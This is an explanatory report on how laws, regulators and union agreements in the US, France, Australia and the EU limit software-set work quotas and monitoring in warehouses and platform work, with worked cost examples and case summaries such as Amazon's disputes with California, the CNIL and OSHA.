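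Judging overrides by actual results is fairer to managers who know something the software doesn't. If a manager adds three people because a tour bus is coming and the bus arrives, the sales justify the decision. This helps much less when a manager adds people to protect the staff. In the example, 20 workers would have been enough on half of all shifts, so the extra people look idle on those shifts. They prevent skipped breaks and sore backs on the rest, but sales figures don't record that.

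The field experiments on overrides have the same limitation. Kesavan and Kushwaha measured profit, and Sun and colleagues measured packing time. Their results are good evidence on those outcomes, but they cannot show whether a less profitable decision made anyone's work easier. Research on staffing also tends to measure output. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022), in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, study how people and software interact when retailers predict demand and schedule staff. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) and the same coauthors examine how managers can make store labor more productive. If productivity is the standard, adding someone to a shift is a mistake unless sales rise enough to match the extra hours.

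In the Gap trial, managers often overrode the software's schedule to keep hours steady, and productivity rose. An employer who measured only how closely managers followed the software would have recorded these overrides as failures and might have blocked them before seeing the sales figures.

Warehouse workers have even less protection than managers when they override the pace set by the software, for instance by slowing down to lift a heavy box properly. A manager who rejects a recommendation can at least give a reason, and may be senior enough to get the system switched off.

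## Laws and agreements that limit the pace of work

A packer who cannot override a target may be able to challenge it if a law or union agreement limits what the employer can demand. The United States has few such rules. In 2001 Congress repealed a months-old federal ergonomics standard, and nothing has replaced it. Since 2022, several US states, France, the Australian state of New South Wales and the European Union have tried other ways to restrict how employers use software to direct work.

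| Kind of limit | Example | What the employer can still optimize |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of targets | Warehouse quota laws in California and New York | The target, provided workers know what it is |
| Ban on targets that prevent breaks | The same laws | The pace between breaks |
| Limit on monitoring | France's case against Amazon | The pace, using whatever data remain lawful |
| General duty to prevent unsafe workloads | New South Wales's law on digital work systems | Any pace that nobody proves unsafe |
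| Bargained limit | Woolworths in Australia | Anything the agreement leaves out |

A limit binds if the employer would choose a different plan without it. A legal maximum of 500 picks an hour does nothing in a warehouse where people pick 300. Even a limit that would bind can fail if breaking it is cheap. For an employer that cares only about money, a breach pays when

gain from the breach > probability of a penalty × size of the penalty

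Suppose a warehouse with 2,000 workers sets an illegal target that makes everyone 5 percent faster. It needs about 95 fewer people to do the same work, which saves about $4.8 million a year at $50,000 each. If the chance of a penalty in any year is one in five, the penalty has to exceed about $24 million to make the illegal target unprofitable. Bad publicity and orders to stop add to the cost, and many employers obey the law without making this calculation. The chance of a penalty depends heavily on whether anyone outside management can see the target and the data.

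### What the quota laws disclose

California's warehouse quota law took effect in 2022 and covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. New York's law uses the same thresholds and has applied since June 19, 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Warehouse Worker Protection Act Requires Covered Employers to Disclose Quotas* (2023). Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have passed similar laws.

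In California, employers must give workers written notice of any quota, including the number of tasks per hour and the discipline for missing it. New York's law also lets current and former workers request their quotas and data on their work speed, and Newsday reports that employers cannot fire anyone for reporting a violation. Insurance Journal's *New York Law Protecting Warehouse Workers From ‘Unreasonable Quotas’ Goes Into Effect* (2023) reports that employers also cannot discipline or fire a worker "exclusively" for missing a quota that they did not disclose or that leaves no time for proper breaks. Because of the word "exclusively", a manager who also cites idle time might argue that the missed quota was not the only reason.

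Telling workers their targets can slow the work even if the targets stay the same. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* describes how workers who don't know how fast they are expected to work end up in a hurried, competitive environment. At Amazon in 2020, for example, a worker who knew that discipline applied only at half the expected rate or less had little reason to rush. But disclosure can also speed people up. A picker comfortable at 280 may go faster after learning that the target is 310.

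### The dispute over what counts as a quota

In 2024, California issued Amazon citations totaling $5,901,700 under its warehouse quota law, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas* (2024). The citations covered two warehouses east of Los Angeles, in Moreno Valley and Redlands. 404 Media reports that the total was based on 59,017 violations at $100 each, with 46,697 at one warehouse and 12,320 at the other.

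The fines were for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas. The citations do not establish that the pace was unsafe or prevented breaks, although some news reports described the fines as a penalty for working people dangerously hard.

Amazon replied that it had no quotas to disclose because it evaluates workers against their peers. The Labor Commissioner holds that a quota exists whenever people must work at a specified speed or face discipline. Weber reports in *California fines Amazon nearly $6M, alleging illegal work quotas at 2 warehouses* that Amazon has appealed.

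Amazon's argument has some force if "specified" means the employer chose a number in advance. In a weekly ranking, nobody knows the cutoff until the week is over. In the earlier example of 20 pickers, if everyone sped up by a tenth, a notice giving last week's lowest rate would be 30 items an hour too low.

The argument against Amazon is that workers can still lose their jobs for being too slow. If a ranking isn't a quota, an employer could avoid the law by replacing fixed targets with rankings, and workers would know less than before. A legislature could close this gap by defining quotas to include rankings and requiring employers to disclose the full rule for discipline and recent cutoffs.

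A written notice costs almost nothing, so a penalty of $100 per violation is probably enough to make employers issue one, if the citations survive the appeal. But an employer can still raise the target the next day without incurring the penalty, as long as it issues new notices.

### Time for breaks

The same laws forbid quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks or using the restroom. California also forbids quotas that would force workers to break safety law, but this ban adds little protection where safety law sets no limit on repetitive motion.

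Suppose a worker has ten paid hours, needs 35 minutes for rest breaks and the restroom, and takes 10 seconds to handle each item. In the remaining 565 minutes, the worker can handle 3,390 items, so the highest quota that allows for breaks is 339 items an hour. Without the breaks it would be 360, so the ban lowers the maximum by about 6 percent. The law doesn't limit the pace during those 565 minutes, so if the employer can get people to handle an item in 8 seconds, the highest lawful quota rises to about 424.

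It is also hard to prove that a quota prevents breaks. At 339 items an hour, a worker who needs 10.5 seconds per item has less than 7 minutes for all breaks in a ten-hour shift. The employer can point to faster colleagues who meet the same quota and still take restroom breaks. Whether the quota is lawful then depends on whose speed the regulator uses. With access to speed data, a slower worker can show that the missed items match the minutes spent on breaks.

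New York has since added a requirement that addresses pace more directly. The New York State Senate's *Warehouse Worker Protection Act* lists an injury reduction program among the law's sections. Employers must have an ergonomist examine jobs for risks to muscles and joints, including rapid pace, and must correct those risks. This could force an employer to lower a target, though redesigning a workstation may satisfy the same duty.

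It is unclear whether the quota laws have reduced injuries. A fall in Amazon's injury rate in California would not be enough to show that they have, because the company reports large falls across the country. A better test would compare injury rates at the same kinds of warehouse before and after each law, in states that adopted laws at different times. Employers already send the federal government injury records for individual sites, so most of the data exist. Researchers would also need to know whether the pace of work that employers expected had changed, because they could learn little about the effect of slower work from a law that nobody obeyed.

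### France's case against Amazon's scanner data

European law can also restrict the data that employers use to enforce a pace of work. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, mainly over its monitoring of workers through their scanners.

According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), three indicators were illegal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law:

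- "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" recorded scanner pauses of ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" recorded pauses of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL objected that workers might have to justify any interruption, however short. It also considered 31 days too long to keep every worker's detailed data. Amazon defended the indicators as a way to find errors and problems in the supply chain, but said it would turn off the signal for fast scanning and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes, as SecurityWeek reported.

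Amazon also challenged the decision before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which overturned much of it on December 23, 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026) ("Overview of December 2025 and January 2026"), the indicators were lawful because they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' privacy, health and safety. However, keeping all of them for 31 days for various purposes was unlawful. The Conseil d'État cut the fine to €15 million.

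The court and the CNIL disagreed partly about how much the indicators covered. PPC Land reports that the court understood the latency indicator to apply only just before and after scheduled breaks, and accepted the idle-time indicator because it excluded pauses of less than ten minutes. The court also reasoned that the fast-scanning signal did not require anyone to work at a particular speed.

That signal was one of the few in such a system that discouraged speed, though only to prevent mistakes. A gap of 1.25 seconds corresponds to 2,880 items an hour, about eight times the highest stowing target that Amazon's US workers reported to the Senate committee. At that threshold, the signal could catch careless scanning but could do little to protect workers' shoulders.

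Even the CNIL's original decision would have left Amazon free to demand a fast pace. The regulator accepted that the company's high performance targets could justify a scanner system. It suggested that weekly totals for each worker were enough to assess performance, and those totals would also be enough to rank workers as Amazon does in its US warehouses. A worker who paused for nine minutes might avoid an idle-time alert, but the pause would still lower their weekly rate.

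Limits on data can still protect workers from having to explain every trip to the restroom, even if the target stays the same. But they also hinder safety research. Amazon's internal studies of speed and injury depended on detailed records of individual work, and a regulator investigating the pace would want similar records. Strict limits on how long managers may use the data, with separate access for safety investigators, would avoid most of this conflict.

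A privacy regulator can find breaches that workers cannot see, because it can inspect the databases, but it is slow. The CNIL inspected Amazon's sites in November 2019, more than six years before the court's ruling ended the case.

### The US ergonomics settlement

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no ergonomics standard, so it relies on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To use this duty against a fast pace of work, a regulator has to prove that the work is hazardous and that a feasible change would reduce the hazard. Washington State's failed case against Amazon shows how hard this can be to prove.

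OSHA cited ten Amazon sites for ergonomic hazards after inspections that began in 2022. The two sides settled in December 2024, the month before trials were due to start. Under the *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024), OSHA withdrew the ergonomics citations at nine sites and kept one at a warehouse in Waukegan, Illinois, where workers handling televisions had not consistently used techniques and equipment for heavy loads. OSHA classed that violation as serious but of low gravity, and Amazon made no admissions in the settlement.

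The penalty for the remaining citation rose from $15,625, then the maximum for a single serious violation, to $145,000, close to the total OSHA had originally sought. Fines of this size would not deter an employer that could save millions by setting a faster pace. OSHA's demand for nationwide changes was probably the stronger reason to settle. The judge had allowed OSHA to pursue those changes, according to the US Department of Labor.

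The agreement covers Amazon's main types of warehouse and delivery station wherever federal OSHA has jurisdiction. California and Washington run their own safety programs, so it doesn't bind Amazon there. At the sites it covers, Amazon must:

- have someone responsible for ergonomics, and train workers and safety staff
- assess the ergonomic risks of each site every year, and again after any change that increases them
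- put in place feasible measures that materially reduce the risks
- give workers ways to report concerns, including an anonymous one
- meet OSHA twice a year to discuss injury trends and pilot projects.

Many of these clauses require Amazon to "continue" existing practices, so they are less demanding than new duties, but the company can no longer quietly drop those practices.

The agreement does not limit expected rates, takt time or discipline for slow work. Its definition of an ergonomic hazard includes repetition, so those assessing a site could conclude that people should pick fewer items. But Amazon's staff make the assessments and decide which measures are feasible. The company abandoned its ergonomists' proposed limit of 1,940 picks a shift, so there is little reason to expect a local safety manager to impose one.

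The agreement also slowed some enforcement. If a worker complains to OSHA about repetitive lifting, the agency normally has to email Amazon and give it two weeks to describe its risk assessments and planned improvements. If OSHA is satisfied with the answer, it will not inspect the site or issue a citation over that hazard. It can skip this step in cases of imminent danger, serious injury or possible retaliation. It can also make monitoring visits to the ten original sites without a warrant.

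This procedure may fix a worn mat or an awkward shelf faster than years of litigation would. It is poorly suited to disputes over pace, because the company that sets the rate also writes the main account of whether the rate is a problem. OSHA can go back to the worker who complained, and it can still inspect if Amazon's answer is inadequate.

The agreement was to last two years, until December 2026. Either side could try to end it after one year, and they could agree to extend it to three. Two years is short for injuries that develop slowly, and any change in injury rates in that time will be hard to attribute to the agreement. It applied to hundreds of sites at once, so there is no obvious comparison group within the company.

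### New South Wales

In February 2026, New South Wales passed a law that applies a general safety duty specifically to "digital work systems", defined as any algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. Employers must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the way such a system allocates work does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

The law also lists risks that employers have to consider. The version that passed the lower house, NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), includes excessive or unreasonable workloads, performance metrics and surveillance, as well as unlawful discrimination. Mallesons reports that opposition parties then changed some of the rights, duties and starting dates.

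In Australian safety law, deciding what is "reasonably practicable" involves weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against what the employer could do about it, including the cost. An employer can't refuse a measure merely because it costs more than it saves. In the staffing example, a duty like this would give the employer a reason to keep the buffer of three or four workers, because its benefit to the staff outweighed its cost. But someone has to establish how much harm the strain does.

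The law will therefore let union officials with a safety entry permit require an employer's help to inspect a digital work system if they suspect a breach. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. An official could, for instance, find out that a store's labor standard had fallen from five minutes per sale to four, when workers might notice only that the evening was busier.

PwC's *When technology becomes a WHS Risk* (2026) calls this expansion of unions' right of entry controversial. Employers are understandably concerned about outsiders looking at systems that contain commercial plans and other people's personal data. The law addresses part of this concern by making the power subject to guidelines from the state regulator, which must consult the public on them.

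According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, only the clauses related to the guidelines took effect on February 18, 2026. The rest, including the main provisions, would follow by proclamation once the guidelines were published. The law firm Holding Redlich thinks the core duties could start sooner, because it reads the law as requiring only the inspection power to wait. The law is too new to have a record of enforcement.

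Lawyers writing in the Law Society Journal expect compliance to depend largely on whether employers can explain how their systems allocate work. Having to explain a target would be useful, because an employer may discover that nobody checked whether workers can sustain it. But employers could also document their systems well and leave the pace of work unchanged.

Other Australian states may follow New South Wales. A national safety review published in October 2026 proposed new protections from AI and workplace surveillance, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*, from the ACTU, the country's main union federation. If national model laws cover the same subject, New South Wales has to review its own.

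### The EU's rules for platforms

The EU's platform work directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through apps, such as food couriers and drivers. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put it into national law. Until a country does so, couriers there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

The directive requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them and affect their pay, assignments and accounts. Platforms may not process certain data, such as data about workers' emotional states or private conversations. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. Platforms must also assess their systems' risks to safety and health, and may not use these systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers.

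The rule on pressure is the most relevant to delivery deadlines. A time limit that riders can meet only by running red lights would probably breach it. But this rule protects only people with an employment relationship, while the rules on data and transparency also cover the self-employed. The directive makes it easier for couriers to show that they are employees, by presuming employment when a platform directs and controls their work. A platform could respond by disguising its control or by loosening it, which might help riders.

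Data protection authorities can impose fines as large as those under the GDPR on platforms that break the rules on data, transparency and human review, but each country sets its own penalties for breaking the safety rules. A platform may therefore face a larger fine for failing to explain a deadline than for setting a dangerous one. To help workers detect problems, the directive lets their representatives consult an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country.

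It doesn't cover ordinary warehouses. Warehouse pickers whose employers use much the same software to set their pace have to rely on privacy law and general safety law.

### The Woolworths strike

Workers can also bargain over the consequences of missing a target. In November 2024, about 1,500 warehouse workers at Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, went on strike over pay and a productivity framework that compared their speed with a standard time for each task. The United Workers Union objected that workers who fell below 100 percent of the standard risked discipline. Woolworths said the framework was fair and that managers took individual circumstances into account.

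The strike lasted 17 days and left many shelves empty. Woolworths estimated that it lost about A$140 million in sales. According to the union, the agreement that ended the strike stopped the company from disciplining workers simply for failing to reach the standard.

A promise like this removes the threat that makes a target powerful, and no one has to prove what pace is safe. The company can still time the work, coach slow workers and use the standards to plan staffing. If it plans for everyone to reach 100 percent and they don't, it will be short of workers, and supervisors may pressure them less formally. Casual workers are especially vulnerable to this pressure, because an employer can stop offering them shifts without disciplining them. China's delivery platforms have likewise agreed to end fines for lateness while keeping their deadlines.

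Breaches of the agreement are easier to spot than breaches of most laws, since workers know when they have been warned for being slow and can take the warning to a union delegate. It is less clear what a breach would cost the employer. The strike cost more than A$5,000 in lost sales per striker per day, far more than California's penalty of $100 per violation. But Australian workers can lawfully strike only while negotiating a new agreement, so until the current one expires, they have to take a breach to the country's workplace tribunal or a court.

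Negotiated limits on the pace of work also require a union that the employer will bargain with. In its settlement with OSHA, Amazon certified that none of the covered sites had an authorized employee representative. Workers at its large warehouse on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022, but the company has contested the result.

### A numerical cap

None of these limits sets a maximum number of items per hour, but a rule for US poultry plants comes closer. Under one federal inspection system, plants without a waiver may run the evisceration line, where workers and machines remove the birds' organs, at no more than 140 birds a minute. The rule exists mainly for food safety. Inspectors can easily check the speed because they are in the plant every day.

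A plant can obey a limit on line speed and still make each worker go faster by putting fewer people on the line. If a plant processing 140 birds a minute cuts the line from 14 workers to 10, each worker's share rises from 10 birds a minute to 14. Research for the US Department of Agriculture, published in January 2025, found that the risk of musculoskeletal disorders rose with the number of birds each worker handled, but was not associated with the speed of the evisceration line. A useful cap would therefore have to apply to the individual worker, as the abandoned limit on Amazon's pickers would have.

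The right cap on pace also depends on the job. Lifting 200 bags of dog food an hour is far harder than lifting 200 phone chargers, so a single cap for all warehouse work would be too loose for heavy items and needlessly strict for light ones. A regulator could instead set a maximum physical load and let employers choose the combination of weight, posture and speed. Employers could then redesign shelves and tools to raise output, provided the regulator checks their estimates of the load.

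### Employers' objections

Cost is the most direct objection to limiting the pace of work. At an assumed $25 an hour, a picker who handles 2,398 items in nine working hours costs the employer about 9.4 cents per item. At 1,940 items, the cost rises to 11.6 cents. The extra 2.2 cents is small for one parcel but adds up to $22 million over a billion items. Customers may pay part of this through higher prices, and some of the extra hours would go to people who want work. The cost is justified if the limits prevent enough injuries, but estimates of how many they prevent still vary widely.

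Employers also have a good case that the rules are vague. The New South Wales definition of a digital work system is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that divides hours by sales, and "excessive or unreasonable" sets no numerical limit for managers to follow. A cautious company may spend heavily on legal advice, while a careless one may do nothing until an inspector arrives. Guidelines and early rulings can clarify a general duty, but only if regulators bring cases. A precise rule is easier to follow but also easier to avoid, as the argument over rankings and quotas in California shows.

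A company that slows down alone pays more per item than its rivals. A rule that applies to all of them removes most of that disadvantage, which gives companies that already treat workers well a reason to support it. They would still compete with warehouses in other states and with those too small for the law to cover. A company that promises same-day delivery has less reason to move to another state, because it needs warehouses near its customers. Weak limits also distort competition. When the CNIL set its original fine, it took into account that Amazon had gained an advantage over other online retailers from the constraints its monitoring placed on workers.
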